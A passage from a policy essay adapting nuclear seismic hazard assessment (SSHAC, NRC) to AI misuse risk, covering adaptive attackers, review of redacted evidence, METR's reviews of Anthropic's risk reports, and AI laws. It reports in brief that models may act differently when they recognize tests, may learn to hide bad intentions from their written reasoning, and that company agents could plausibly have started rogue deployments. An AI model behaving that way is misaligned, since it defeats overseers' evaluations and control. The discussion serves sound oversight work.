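Most participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted updates to be triggered by events, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of an important assumption. A fixed schedule can be too slow when things change quickly and create unnecessary work when they don't. But developers use AI models internally before releasing them, and outsiders may not notice a triggering event during that period. Scheduled checks would help catch these events.

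All of this assumes that a full study already exists. NRC tells a sponsor without a Level 3 or 4 study to start with one, and no such study exists for AI misuse. The first study would be worth its cost only if much of it stayed valid, so it should focus on what changes slowly, such as where novices fail without help. The parts that depend on a particular AI model could be kept separate and updated more often.

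### Attackers and defenders who respond

Attackers and defenders adapt to each other, sometimes within a single attack. But most current AI risk models describe one likely attack against one assumed set of defenses, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

A logic tree can include responses that the team has thought of. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time with stolen passwords and 15% of the time by exploiting outdated software. The company then improves its password security, which cuts the first figure to 2%. If attackers keep using passwords, the success rate falls by nine-tenths. If they switch to the software, it falls by only a quarter. A team that gives switching a weight of 0.7 would estimate

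0.7 × 15% + 0.3 × 2% = 11.1%

The team could use the same tree to compare this defense with one that protects against both routes.

A harder problem arises when attackers know something the team doesn't. Suppose the team knows that one of two routes succeeds 20% of the time and the other 5%, but not which is which. If it weights the two possibilities equally to reflect its uncertainty, each route has a mean success rate of 12.5%. But an attacker who can easily test both routes will learn which is easier, choose it, and succeed 20% of the time.

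The team can avoid this error by working out the attacker's best choice on each branch before averaging. If wⱼ is the weight of branch j, and pᵣⱼ is the chance of success by route r on that branch, then

Σⱼ wⱼ maxᵣ(pᵣⱼ) ≥ maxᵣ(Σⱼ wⱼ pᵣⱼ)

The left side (20% here) is the success rate of an attacker who knows which branch is true, and the right side (12.5%) is the rate for one who knows no more than the team. Real attackers probably fall between these. Seismologists don't need this step because where an earthquake strikes doesn't depend on which buildings are weakest.

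No weighting scheme can cover a tactic nobody has imagined. Workshop participants thought many current models may give only a lower bound on risk, because the models cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Analysts could simulate attackers and defenders reacting to each other over time, but each reaction would need its own uncertain estimates. They could instead keep the model simple and update it often.

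In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) contrast AI with power equipment, whose overall failure rate engineers can calculate from the failure rates of its parts. An AI system may fail in new ways, and its developer may change it after the assessment. They therefore recommend estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities.

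Order-of-magnitude bands work better for the total risk from a rare scenario than for a single node. In the laboratory example, the two definitions of "strong help" led to estimates of 0.20 and 0.125. Both fall between 0.1 and 1, so a team using bands would not have noticed the misunderstanding.

Some AI models may behave differently when they recognize a test. METR thought that Opus 4 might have learned to do this without showing it in its written reasoning. It also thought that Anthropic had been too confident in ruling out an effect on its safety tests. METR was less worried because Opus 4's abilities were limited. A TI team could add a branch for the possibility that test results are misleading, but it would need evidence other than those results to set the branch's weight.

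Analysts can still use a weighted model to work out what would follow if attackers behaved in specified ways, and which defenses work under several such assumptions. The model is much less reliable for forecasting next year's attacks.

### Reviewing restricted evidence

The NRC encourages seismic hazard studies to open their workshops to outside observers. These have included regulators and power companies from other countries, and they can commonly ask questions at the end of the day. The same openness would be dangerous in a study of biological misuse, where experts might spend three days discussing which steps novices fail at and how to get past them.

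Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favored tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the main findings and trusted technical bodies get the details. They thought outsiders could often learn more from a risk model's structure than from its numbers, which tend to be more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. In biology, however, the structure may be sensitive too, since an accurate list of the steps that stop novices could help an attacker.

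METR's 2025 review shows one way to examine evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the version it planned to publish, with the cuts marked. The cuts concerned matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ from one another. METR then considered four things:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed
- whether the stated reasons for removing it were sound
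- whether the cuts struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the cuts justified on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarize some information that mattered to the conclusions, and Anthropic added more detail to the public version.

METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a relevant ability. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out signs of bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Few of the hazard studies' records contain such direct evidence that an outside reviewer's questions changed an assessment.

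Some of the checks were limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but completed only one interview before publication. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used for the models.

Anthropic again cited misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for cutting text from its Opus 4.6 report, and said it would ask internal and external reviewers whether the cuts were appropriate. METR (2026) applied the same four criteria, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

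These reviews dealt with what AI models might do on their own. Anthropic's 2025 report explicitly excluded the risk that a model could help novices make biological weapons. Evidence on that risk may need stricter controls than a company's trade secrets do, and reviewers might need security clearances as well as technical knowledge.

A SSHAC study could handle restricted evidence by letting every TI team member and reviewer see all of it, then publishing a version with the redactions marked. The PPRP could state in its closure letter whether any redaction affected the conclusions. If only two members of the team had access, the others could not defend the whole model, which NRC expects them to do. Those two could supply an interface quantity, such as how often an AI model gives correct advice at a particular step, but the rest of the team would have to take it on trust. Giving everyone access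 would avoid this problem but would exclude any expert who couldn't get permission.

Companies also need a reason to share bad news. Some workshop participants suggested legal protection for those who disclose a risk in good faith before a fix exists. They also pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model for a trusted intermediary. That system was set up because companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to regulators.

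### Who could sponsor, integrate and review

Many of the people who know most about an AI model work for the company that built it. The NRC recommends documenting potential conflicts of interest rather than automatically disqualifying people who have them.

For a joint node, the NRC's rule that no single organization should dominate a TI team would have to apply to each field separately. Suppose a team has six members, and its only two machine learning experts work for the developer under assessment. The developer employs only a third of the team, but that third includes everyone qualified to question its test results. Disclosing the conflict would warn readers but would not give the team an independent opinion.

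The developer's staff could still be resource experts or proponents, since people in those roles need inside knowledge but don't decide how much weight each view gets. The machine learning integrators could come from universities, evaluation organizations or other developers. A competitor's employee would also have a conflict of interest, though a different one.

A public agency would be the most obvious sponsor. Several developers could also share the cost, as the sponsors of the large American hazard studies did, but each would have to trust the team with information its competitors would want.

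Reviewers need the most independence from the sponsor, but in a SSHAC study the sponsor controls all appointments, directly or indirectly. Jackson and colleagues include random assignment of evaluators in their list of research priorities. This would stop a developer from choosing a sympathetic evaluator, but it requires a reasonably large pool, and suitable experts are scarce.

METR has reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR itself assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

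| | SSHAC review panel | METR's 2025 review | METR's 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | TI team | Anthropic | METR |
| What the reviewer or assessor saw | The team's data, workshops and model | The full report, written answers and one staff interview | Internal AI models, their raw reasoning and confidential information |
| Company or sponsor control | Sponsor's manager chooses the chair | Anthropic checked the review before publication | Companies could redact information or withdraw silently |

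Anthropic made no changes to METR's 2025 review. METR understood Anthropic's check as protection for confidential information, not as a right to approve METR's conclusions. In the 2026 pilot, the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

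METR acknowledged that a company could have left the pilot at any point before approving the use of its confidential information, and that readers would not have known. It also said that it noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships with developers. A SSHAC reviewer may face similar pressure in a small field, but a sponsor that dislikes the review can't withdraw from a nuclear safety requirement.

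Outside reviewers can still reject a developer's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) posted a review of Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff, which METR criticized for its small sample and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on this evidence alone, but agreed with it because of later evidence, including its own tests.

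A PPRP could not have endorsed a poorly supported conclusion, even if it was correct. METR's published review serves a similar purpose by separating whether the conclusion is right from whether the report supports it. A reader can see that the risk was probably low and that Anthropic's original report didn't establish this.

Outside review is also still partly optional. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the power to request an external review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so.

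### What the law requires

Nuclear plant owners pay for hazard studies because binding rules require them, and an NRC guide names the SSHAC process as an acceptable way to assess the hazard. The result has a defined use in the plant's design. Owners who choose a lower SSHAC level for a safety-critical plant can expect a longer review and more work to show that they have met the objectives.

Rules for AI developers are newer and less specific. The European and Californian rules call for risk assessments but leave most of the method open, according to Jackson and colleagues. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the newer state laws. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

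| Jurisdiction | Status | Main requirements for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act obligations apply, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories to the code of practice also agree to model and estimate them |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and assessments of catastrophic risk, and report serious incidents within 15 days |
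| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

California's law defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. A nuclear designer also works with a specified annual frequency. Without a similar figure for AI, a developer has less reason to find out whether a novice's chance of success is 0.125 or 0.20.

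The European rules come closest to creating demand for a weighted estimate, because the code calls for risk modeling. The Commission can also evaluate AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The rules still lack a counterpart to NRC's guide that would tell developers what kind of risk model the Commission would accept.

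Illinois will create demand for independent auditors, which could help enlarge the pool of reviewers. The effect on risk estimates depends on what the auditors examine. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework could pass without estimating any probabilities.

Touzet and colleagues outline a system closer to the nuclear one. Regulators would require developers to model specific scenarios, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing deployment. Policymakers would first have to decide how much risk to accept. The estimates would also have to be repeatable. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop expected that enforcing preset limits would require simpler models than exploratory research does.
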